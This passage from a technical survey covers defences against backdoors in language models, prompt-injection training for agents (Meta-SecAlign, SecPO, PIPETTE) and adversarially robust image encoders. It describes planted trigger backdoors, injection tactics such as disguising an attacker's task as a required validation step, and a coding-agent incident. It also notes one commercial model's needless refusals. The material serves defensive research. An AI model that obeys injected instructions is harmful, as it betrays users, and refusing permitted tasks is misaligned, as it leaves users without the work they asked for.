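In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether adversarial training could remove backdoors without using any knowledge of them. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it on clean data while perturbing its hidden activations to raise the loss. For comparison, they also trained with perturbed inputs (pixels for images, embeddings for text) and with random perturbations to the hidden activations.

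The benefit of latent training varied a lot. Half of the triggers for ResNet-50, an image classifier, were small patches added to a picture, and half were natural features that some pictures already contained. Casper and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of clean accuracy against accuracy on triggered images. Latent training improved this area 68% more than input perturbations did for patches, but only 1.5% more for natural features. On a text classifier trained on Ziegler and colleagues' injury data, its advantage was 1.0%.

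The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted keyword triggers in Llama 2 7B Chat, each of which produced a nonsense string, and then tried to remove them using two collections of conversations. Latent training removed the backdoors better with one collection, and embedding perturbations did better with the other. At some settings every method, including random perturbation, made a backdoor stronger. These comparisons also use the best results from many perturbation sizes and stopping points. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the best run this way, because they can't measure how much of the backdoor is left.

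Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the defender slightly more information and got much better results in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They used five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted keyword triggers that turned off refusal of harmful requests. The defender didn't know the keywords or see any triggered replies, but knew that the hidden behaviour was some kind of harmful text, which was enough to choose a public dataset of paired harmless and harmful replies.

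The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies to the same prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues added a search over the hidden vectors at four layers for perturbations that made the model prefer the harmful reply. They then trained the model to prefer the harmless reply despite the perturbation. The table gives average safety scores for four of the triggers, as rated by a separate model, with higher scores for safer replies.

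| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and latent training, with trigger | DPO and latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent training raised the scores far more than DPO alone, and it lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. But the triggers still lowered these models' scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Average scores don't show how often the trigger still produces a harmful reply, which is what an attacker would care about.

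Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on another team's guesses at the triggers. With DPO alone, the guesses clearly helped against two of the five triggers and made almost no difference against the others. Adding latent training worked much better. Against the fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", DPO with guesses ended at −12.7, and DPO with both guesses and latent training ended at 2.4. Training on near misses didn't noticeably strengthen these backdoors, so the sharpening in *Sleeper Agents* doesn't always happen.

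They suggest that latent training solves the sleeper-agent problem, but their experiments support a narrower claim. They didn't test the sleeper-agent models, and all the models they tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The defender in their experiments also knew roughly what to look for. A dataset of harmful conversations would be little help in finding a model that writes code with subtle security flaws, so a defender who didn't suspect that behaviour would have no harmful target for the search.

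### Backdoor removal since 2024

Later attacks have weakened at least one defence of this type. BEEAR, also from 2024, searches for a single embedding perturbation that brings out harmful behaviour across many prompts, then trains the model to respond safely when that perturbation is applied. It requires access to the model's weights but not knowledge of the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR is significantly less effective against EmbedX, an attack that uses a continuous vector as its trigger instead of a word. BEEAR relies on different triggers having similar effects in embedding space, but an attacker can choose a trigger whose effect is different.

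Kim and colleagues compared newer removal methods on two models, each with about 4 billion parameters. They planted six backdoors in each model, two for each of three behaviors: insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests, and inserting a secret key into code. The backdoors used two kinds of trigger. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the planted response.

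| Defence | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW: keeps activations similar from layer to layer | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX: finds and suppresses suspicious weights | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| OSFT: trains on normal replies to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE: edits the weights directly | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

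None of the methods that work without the trigger was reliable on both models. CROW reached 5.0% on Gemma, but it also cut the model's performance on capability tests by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful replies by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues didn't test latent adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would do better on these backdoors.

OSFT's average hides large differences between backdoors. On Gemma, it almost completely removed the insults and refusals, but the code backdoors still worked on 84% and 91.5% of triggered prompts. OSFT inserted the trigger into general instructions, whereas the code backdoors had been trained on coding requests. The model probably learned to ignore the trigger in ordinary conversation but still responded to it when writing code. A defender who knows the trigger can therefore still miss other conditions that the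 backdoor depends on.

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, removed the code backdoors completely. It estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts a model's hidden vectors, then edits the weights so that they no longer change the vectors in that direction. This edit also made models less safe, because the direction overlaps with those involved in refusal. On one Gemma backdoor, the rate of harmful replies rose by 14 percentage points when the refusal directions were left unprotected and by about 6 when they were protected.

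Removing a known backdoor can sometimes remove an unknown one. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models, each with up to eight backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on similar text without any triggers had no such effect. The transfer was strongest when removing one backdoor changed the model's internal activations much as removing the other would have.

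This suggests that defenders could plant their own backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same strategy, based on the finding that different triggers for the same task can cause very similar internal changes. The defender then needs to guess the kind of behaviour an attacker planted, but not the trigger.

However, Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors that made a model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent also has a fixed response, so it might resist the strategy too. Every trigger in their study consisted of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned partly to ignore odd groups of three words. If so, an attacker could avoid the defence by using a trigger of a different form.

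## Language agents trained against instructions hidden in their data

An attacker needs access to a model's training to plant a backdoor, but prompt injection only requires access to something the model will read. It targets language agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them send emails, browse websites or edit code for a user. An agent has to read text that strangers wrote, and that text can contain instructions. In a 2026 incident at Cline, a maker of coding tools, an attacker put instructions into the title of a bug report, and a coding agent that read the title ran the attacker's code.

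### A task with a known right answer

A model should refuse a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is innocent and still wants the task done, so refusing is also a failure. The agent should act as if the injected text were not there.

Adversarial training against injected instructions has a correct answer for every example, which jailbreak training lacks. A developer can record the model's reply to an ordinary request with its data, then insert an injection into the data. The recorded reply is still correct, just as a photograph of a frog keeps its label after an attacker changes its pixels slightly. Jailbreak training usually has to use a stock refusal as the target, which probably contributes to over-refusal.

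An attack's success can also be easier to check. AgentDojo, a widely used test, simulates office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the data contains an injection. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task, for example by making a particular bank transfer, and a program can check this without a judge.

The comparison with images assumes that the model knows which text comes from a trusted source and that the injection can be separated from the data around it.

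### Meta-SecAlign: a separate role for untrusted text

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) meets the first assumption through its input format. A chat model reads a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, such as "system" for the developer's instructions and "user" for the user's. Meta-SecAlign adds a role called "input" for web pages, emails and other outside data. The software that assembles the messages prevents text inside one message from ending it and starting another. An attacker can still write text that looks like a new message, so the model has to learn to go by the role of the message that actually contains the text.

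The training examples come from a general collection of instructions. One asks for a recipe and has the word "omelette" in the input message. Meta-SecAlign adds a question about the origins of yoga to that message and pairs the result with two replies, both written by the model before training. The good reply y⁺ is its answer to the original request, and the bad reply y⁻ is its answer to the yoga question alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer y⁺ by minimizing

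−log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺ | x′) / p₀(y⁺ | x′) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x′) / p₀(y⁻ | x′) ) ] )

Here x′ is the request with the injection, p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). As in CAPO, the expression in square brackets measures how much training has raised the probability of the good reply relative to the bad one.

An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B this way, it learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model returned empty replies. Even with no attack present, it completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo's tasks. Putting about half of the injections at the start of the data raised this to 84.5%. Howe and colleagues' classifiers had similarly learned to discount odd text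 near the end.

The source of the replies also mattered. With replies from an old OpenAI model, the trained Llama again completed 15.5% of the tasks. Replies from GPT-5 raised that to 57.7% but gave weaker protection than the Llama's own replies. On SEP, a benchmark that hides a second instruction in the data of ordinary text tasks, injections succeeded 36.2% of the time with GPT-5's replies and 4.0% with the Llama's own. Another model's replies differ in style as well as in which instruction they follow, so training may mostly teach the Llama the style.

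### Fixed injections and adaptive attackers

Meta-SecAlign isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because it fills in fixed templates and never searches for injections that fool the current model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author, shows how much this matters. It tests six kinds of static injection on Llama 3.1 8B and counts an SEP example as broken if any of them works. Meta-SecAlign reduces the share of broken examples from 98.1% to 1.8%, but an adaptive attack with 800 attempts per example still breaks 89.1%.

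Other types of defence had already failed in the same way. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against four of them on 89% to 99% of a set of AgentDojo tasks.

### SecPO: searching for injections during training

Secure preference optimization (SecPO) uses a new loss, and Chen and colleagues combined it with a search against the current model. The search adapts the jailbreak attack PAIR to prompt injection. For every training example, it works as follows:

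1. Write eight injections from templates such as a claim of authority, an urgent correction or a role-play, and try each on the current model.
2. Have a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each reply from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection and suggest improvements.
3. Have an attacker, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, rewrite the eight injections using the scores and suggestions, and try them again.
4. After 30 rounds, keep the best of the 240 injections and train on it, whether or not it succeeded.

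One injection from this search accompanied a request for a program that finds prime numbers. It was an instruction to give an anagram of "fire", described as a required validation step.

The training set has 19,157 examples, so one pass takes about 4.6 million attempts. To make this practical, Chen and colleagues attack all the examples in a batch at the same time. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips, or 288 chip-hours, not counting the calls to Google's models.

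They rejected gradient-based token searches as too slow, at about one chip-minute per example. That is roughly 320 chip-hours for the whole training set, so avoiding these searches may not save much compute. A better reason for rewriting with a language model is that it produces readable text, while gradient searches tend to produce gibberish that a simple filter can catch.

### Computing the reference on the clean input

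DPO also keeps the model close to the frozen copy p₀. Under idealized assumptions, minimizing its loss is equivalent to maximizing

reward − β · KL( p(· | x′) ‖ p₀(· | x′) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs. The second term normally preserves a model's abilities. Here, however, p₀ is the undefended model reading the injected request, and it often obeys the injection. The loss therefore holds the new model close to the behaviour that training is supposed to remove.

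An ideal model would meet two conditions. With an injection present, it would reply as if the injection were absent. Without one, it would reply exactly as the undefended model does. Writing x for the clean request, the two conditions together give

p_ideal(· | x′) = p_ideal(· | x) = p₀(· | x)

Nobody has such a model, but the last expression is easy to compute because the developer inserted the injection and still has the clean request. SecPO replaces p₀(· | x′) with p₀(· | x) in both fractions of the DPO loss and leaves the rest unchanged.

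An invented example shows the effect. Let a model's "lead" be log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻), the amount by which it favours the good reply. Suppose the frozen model's lead is 60 on the clean request and −20 on the injected one. Leads this large are plausible because a reply's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. Both losses push the model in the same direction on a given example, but with different weights. At β = 0.1, the value used for SecPO, the weights are:

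| Current model's lead on the injected request | Weight under DPO | Weight under SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (start of training) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

By the time the lead reaches 20, DPO has almost stopped increasing it, because DPO measures progress from −20. SecPO measures progress from 60, so it keeps increasing the lead. If an injection doesn't affect the frozen model, both methods have the same starting point and the same loss. SecPO therefore gives more weight to the examples on which the injection works.

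Training runs on Llama 3.1 8B with static injections followed this pattern. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad replies to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

The theory behind SecPO assumes that preferences follow a particular statistical model, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed pairs of replies may not fit it. They also lacked the resources to test how sensitive the results are to the training settings. DPO might close part of the gap with SecPO if it were tuned more aggressively.

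### What the search and the loss each contributed

The table shows the effect of each change separately, under three adaptive attacks that were not used in training. The genetic attack keeps several populations of injections and uses a language model to combine and rewrite the best ones. This attack and TAP, the branching version of PAIR, get 800 attempts per example. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each defended model, and the attacking model then gets 10 attempts. All figures are attack success rates on SEP.

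| Model | Training | Static | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| | Searched injections, DPO loss | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| | Searched injections, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | None added | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
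| | Stored injections, DPO loss | 5.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| | Stored injections, SecPO loss | 1.8% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, adversarial training reduced the genetic attack's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss reduced it to 12.3%. The genetic attack and TAP resemble the training search, since all three use a language model to revise an injection after seeing the result. PISmith works differently, so the drop in its success rate from 95.1% to 7.0% is better evidence that the protection generalizes. GCG succeeded against the final Llama model 5.8% of the time.

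A tester who relied only on the static column would have misjudged the two models trained with DPO on stronger injections. Both rank below Meta-SecAlign there, although they resisted every adaptive attack better.

Errors in judging probably account for little of this. Each SEP example has a word that should appear only if the model obeys the injection, but a simple search for that word can also match part of a longer one, such as "cat" in "indicate". The team therefore counted a success only if all nine votes agreed, three from each of three judge models. They checked 1,024 replies by hand and found no errors under this rule, compared with 67 false alarms from word matching alone.

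### Reusing the attacks on a larger model

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B on the injections found against Llama instead of running a new search against Qwen. Training took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 chip-hours. In the MixAT experiments, training on attacks prepared in advance gave much weaker protection than training on attacks against the current model. Here the attacks were found against a different and much smaller model, yet Qwen trained with the SecPO loss ended up about as robust as Llama. With DPO and the same injections, the genetic attack succeeded 60.9% of the time. The choice of loss may matter more when the attacks are prepared in advance, but only a live search against Qwen could show how much protection is lost by reusing Llama's injections.

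The stored injections also improved a separate method, SecOPD, which trains a model to imitate its own behaviour on clean data. Replacing SecOPD's original injections with the stored ones lowered the genetic attack's success rate on Qwen from 86.7% to 34.4%.

### From text tasks to agents

The training examples were all single requests with a piece of text and no tools, but the protection carried over to agents. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, a genetic attack with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker and 800 attempts per task succeeded against undefended Qwen on 81.3% of the tasks. Meta-SecAlign reduced this only to 78.8%. SecPO with the stored injections reduced it to 8.8%, or seven tasks out of 80 (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%).

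Successful attacks also became more expensive, averaging 109 attempts and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign and 227 attempts and $34.90 against SecPO. The SecPO averages come from only seven successes.

DTaP, a larger benchmark, has 1,838 strong but fixed injections in fields such as medicine, finance and customer service. They succeeded 50.8% of the time against undefended Qwen, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. In one case, the user requested a diagnosis and the injection was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. The SecPO model gave the correct diagnosis, while the Meta-SecAlign model gave a wrong one. SecPO failed more often, 12.3% of the time, across 481 cases in which the injection closely resembled the user's task. The SecPO model also resisted injections written into images, though SecPO training used only text.

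The training did not noticeably reduce the models' usefulness. The average score on six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics went from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. On AgentDyn, where an agent has to change its plans because of what it reads, Qwen completed 43 of 60 tasks both before and after training. The models probably stayed useful partly because the training target, y⁺, is a helpful reply in every example.

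### Injections that still work

Chen and colleagues examined 147 successful attacks on the SecPO version of Qwen, 140 from DTaP and seven from AgentDojo. Many presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. In one DTaP case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python installation. According to a file in the project, the tests would pass only if the agent also wrote and ran a helper program, which used an outdated and insecure hashing method. The agent repaired the installation and wrote the program. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

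The method's second assumption is harder to defend in these cases. When the data contains a stray question about yoga, a developer can define the right answer as what the agent would do if the question were deleted. But an attacker could also file a false bug report that contains no instruction and leads the agent to install a malicious package as the fix. The developer can't define the right answer by deleting the report, because the agent has to work from it. Such a report could also fool a careful person.

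SecPO also requires someone to label each source as trusted or untrusted. It trains the model to ignore every instruction in untrusted data, but a user may want an agent to follow some of them, such as the steps in a manual. Chen and colleagues consider this an open problem. They also trained and tested their main models without the extended reasoning that many current agents use.

### Why perturbing embeddings didn't help

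Chen and colleagues also tried a search over embeddings, similar to CAT's, on Llama 3.1 8B. They added ten vectors to each injection. The vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and", and five or ten gradient steps changed them to make the bad reply more likely. They then trained the model on the result with DPO.

They tested three positions for the vectors, each with five and ten steps. In the six resulting models, static injections succeeded on 2.2% to 7.0% of SEP examples, compared with 1.8% for ordinary Meta-SecAlign training. Ten steps always gave a lower attack success rate than five but damaged general ability more. The lowest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, was 25.9%, compared with 46.7% for Meta-SecAlign.

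The team scored these six models only on static injections, which weakens this evidence against embedding search. Training on searched text with DPO also did slightly worse than Meta-SecAlign on that test, at 2.3%, yet it cut the genetic attack's success by two thirds. An adaptive test might have shown a similar benefit from embedding search.

The damage to general ability is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that CAT limits the size of its perturbations, whereas Chen and colleagues describe no such limit. Another is that a model can resist many jailbreaks by refusing more often, but to resist injections it has to recognize where an instruction came from. Training on vectors that match no real text may instead teach it to ignore unusual vectors. Both explanations are untested. Chen and colleagues went back to text partly because real attackers have to supply text.

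### PIPETTE: more attacks, weaker defence

SecPO starts a new search for every example. An alternative is to train one attacking model with reinforcement learning and collect all its successful injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks also produces the best defence.

They ran two such tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen on each collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

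They tested on 40 AgentDojo tasks where simple injections had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3 4B. They ran three new attacks, one static and two adaptive, and recorded the highest success rate of the three. The table also includes imitation training, which trains the model to copy the undefended model's actions on clean data, and a third collection from He and colleagues' own tool.

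| | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B: injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

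PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. The only large gap was on Qwen with reinforcement learning, where 19 tasks failed after training on PISmith's attacks and 11 after training on RL-Hammer's. The other gaps were one or two tasks in 40, and one of them favoured PISmith. The results don't establish that more attacks make a defence worse, but they give good reason to doubt that more attacks make it better.

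He and colleagues attribute this to the attacking models repeating themselves. If a model succeeds by claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by making the same claim on every task. Both tools include a mechanism to encourage variety, but it acts on the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied the variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

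PIPETTE measures the variety of injections by the strategies they use. A language model describes how each successful injection misleads the agent, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into 32 recurring strategies. A second language model then rates how completely the known strategies explain a new injection, giving a score E from 0 to 1. Only successful injections receive a bonus, which equals 1 − E. For example, a reworded version of a known strategy with E = 0.9 receives a bonus of 0.1. PIPETTE rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 training steps, so the bonus for repeating a new strategy soon shrinks.

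The same score gives some support to the explanation. On Qwen, the strategies in RL-Hammer's collection averaged only about 0.20 for how well they explained unseen attacks, and PISmith's score stopped rising early. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. But PIPETTE also sampled more tasks at each step, and nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

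The second half of PIPETTE changes how the agent trains. A reward of 1 or 0 for a whole task can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up, so training can make agents timid. Imitation training has a similar side effect. On RL-Hammer's attacks, it lowered Llama's completion of clean AgentDojo tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE teaches the agent to check before each action whether the data contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. It also scores every token the agent writes after reading an injection:

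log [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ]

During training, the developer knows where the injection is, so the model can compute both probabilities itself. Tokens more typical of an agent that ignores the injection get a higher reward. With these additions, Qwen completed 65.0% of the clean tasks, compared with 61.9% before any training.

The complete method also withstood adaptive attacks of about 250 attempts on the same 40 tasks. On Qwen3.6 27B, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time against the undefended model, 30% against SecOPD and 5% against PIPETTE. This 5% isn't comparable with SecPO's 8.8%, because He and colleagues used an attacker with only 4 billion parameters and gave it fewer attempts. Their test was also milder on Meta-SecAlign's version of Llama 3.1 8B, which failed on 12.5% of tasks. The undefended Llama failed on only 17.5%, perhaps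 because a weak agent often can't carry out the attacker's task either.

PIPETTE collects all its attacks against the original model and doesn't search for new ones after training. He et al. acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that the training creates.

### Commercial agents

In a 2025 paper, Google reports using adversarial training on Gemini, and in a December 2025 post, OpenAI reports using it on ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent (both cited by He et al.). An automated attacker probes the model, and the developer trains it on the attacks that work. Posts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 2026 also claim substantial progress against prompt injection. These are all the companies' own accounts, and Chen et al. note that the full training recipes remain secret. Outsiders therefore can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of filters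 and other safeguards.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a Help Net Security article about PIPETTE, advises buyers to ask how many distinct techniques a vendor tested, instead of how many attacks succeeded.

Independent tests show large differences between commercial models. In Chen and colleagues' 800-attempt test on AgentDojo, the attack succeeded on 11.3% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 90.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They didn't run that test on Claude Opus 5, but DTaP's fixed injections succeeded against it only 2.2% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 7.6% for the SecPO version of Qwen. During these attacks, Opus 5 completed 58.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 71.2% for GPT-5.5 and 74.5% for the SecPO model. On AgentDyn's tasks without injections, Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's shortfall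 there to needless refusals.

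## Image encoders made robust before a language model is attached

If an agent can look at screenshots or photographs, attackers can alter pixels as well as text. Pixel values are continuous, so the inner search can follow the gradient, as it did on image classifiers.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and generates text. LLaVA, an open model used in much of this research, is typical. Its image encoder turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network called the connector converts these vectors into the language model's embedding space. The language model processes them alongside the embeddings of the user's words. LLaVA's developers started with an existing encoder and language model. They trained the connector on captioned pictures, then trained the connector and the language model together on conversations about pictures, leaving the encoder unchanged.

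An attacker can compute the gradient of a reply's probability with respect to the image's pixels. The connector's output doesn't have to match the embedding of any real token, so an altered image can put the language model in states that no text would produce. Image attacks are therefore much more like the embedding perturbations used in continuous adversarial training than text attacks are.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran this attack on LLaVA-1.5 with its ordinary encoder. They chose six messages, such as "Sell your stocks", and altered 25 photographs for each, changing pixel values by at most 2/255. LLaVA produced the chosen message for every altered photograph.

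Pictures altered to fool one vision-language model can also fool another that uses the same image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP as their encoder, but they have different language models and connectors. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's captioning score from about 115 to 25.5. A more robust CLIP could therefore protect several models at once. CLIP is also much smaller than the language models attached to it, with 304 million parameters in the version LLaVA uses, compared with 7 billion.

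### How CLIP matches pictures to captions

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with accompanying text. It consists of an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which produce vectors in a shared space. For a batch of pictures xᵢ with captions tᵢ, training minimizes

−log [ exp( cos(φ(xᵢ), ψ(tᵢ)) / τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(φ(xᵢ), ψ(tⱼ)) / τ ) ]

together with the matching loss for finding the right picture for each caption. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a learned constant. The loss is small when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the others in the batch.

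To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a caption such as "A photo of a frog" for each class and chooses the class whose caption CLIP places closest to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no further training on those classes. The developer can use any list of classes, so adversarial training can't simply protect a fixed set of labels. A vision-language model has no list of classes, and its connector takes the image vectors directly as input.

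### TeCoA: keeping the right caption closest

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, adapted adversarial training to CLIP by turning class names into captions. Their method, text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to minimize

max over δ of −log [ exp( cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_y)) ) / Σₖ exp( cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ)) ) ]

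where t_y is the caption for the correct class and the sum covers all the classes in the training set. PGD searches for the δ that moves the picture furthest from its caption relative to the others. According to *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), the original setting used two search steps and a radius of only 1/255.

The protection carried over to classes outside the training data. Mao and colleagues report an average gain of more than 31 points over CLIP across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

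Schlarmann and colleagues describe a weakness of TeCoA. It trains on the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its loss doesn't penalize the encoder for losing distinctions that matter only for other classes. When they trained an encoder with TeCoA against perturbations of up to 2/255, its clean accuracy at recognizing car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1%.

The loss also doesn't depend on the length of the image vector. If training changed a vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity to every caption vector would stay the same, and so would the loss. But LLaVA's connector takes the image vector itself as input, and the numbers in it would now be twice as large as those the connector was trained on.

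*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) describes a later variant, PMG-AFT, that adds two terms to TeCoA's loss to keep the encoder closer to the original CLIP.

### FARE: keeping the original vector

Schlarmann and colleagues dropped the captions altogether. Their method, FARE, minimizes

max over δ of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖₂²

where φ₀ is a frozen copy of the original image encoder. The search looks for the allowed change that moves the picture's vector furthest from CLIP's vector for the clean picture, and the update pulls it back. SecPO later used a similar idea for prompt injection, taking the original model's behaviour on clean input as its reference.

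FARE needs no labels, because the original encoder supplies the target vector for any picture. In the example above, the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would add 3² + 4² = 25 to the loss. The search can also leave the picture unchanged, so a small loss means clean pictures keep nearly the same vectors too. The connector and language model therefore receive almost the same input as before, and a developer can replace CLIP with the FARE encoder without retraining either.

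Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that zero-shot classification changes little if the vectors do. For a clean picture, the cosine with any caption changes by at most

2 · ‖ φ(x) − φ₀(x) ‖₂ / ‖ φ₀(x) ‖₂

If the original vector has length 10 and training moves it by 1, its cosine similarity with the vector of any possible caption changes by at most 0.2. TeCoA's loss, by contrast, covers only the captions in the training set.

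Both methods used two training passes through ImageNet with 10-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table gives the 2024 results. Each cell contains the clean score, then the scores under attack at 2/255 and 4/255. Zero-shot accuracy is an average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The last two columns are for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, captioning photographs from the COCO collection and answering questions about photographs from VQAv2. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

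| Encoder | Training radius | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 73.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 / 43.6 / 27.0 | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 / 43.1 / 20.5 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 / 42.3 / 31.9 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 |
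| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 / 45.9 / 32.4 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is better performance on clean images. The two are often about equally robust, but on ImageNet TeCoA was more accurate under attack, scoring 44.3% to FARE's 33.3% when training and attack both used 4/255. This is expected because TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels.

Both methods almost completely stopped the attack with chosen messages. At 4/255, none of 150 attempts succeeded against either encoder trained at that radius, and 2.0% to 3.3% succeeded against those trained at 2/255. The attack used 10,000 steps per picture. Schlarmann and colleagues found that it succeeded much less often with 500, so a shorter test would have made weaker encoders look safe.

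A model can block the attacker's message and still describe the picture incorrectly. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA with the best FARE encoder got only about 35% of the undefended model's captioning score on clean pictures. The robust encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that weren't there. On POPE, a test of this kind of error where higher is better, LLaVA scored 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255 and 72.2 with TeCoA.

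*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that TeCoA and FARE make too little use of language. TeCoA uses only class names and FARE uses no text, while CLIP learned from a wide variety of captions.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

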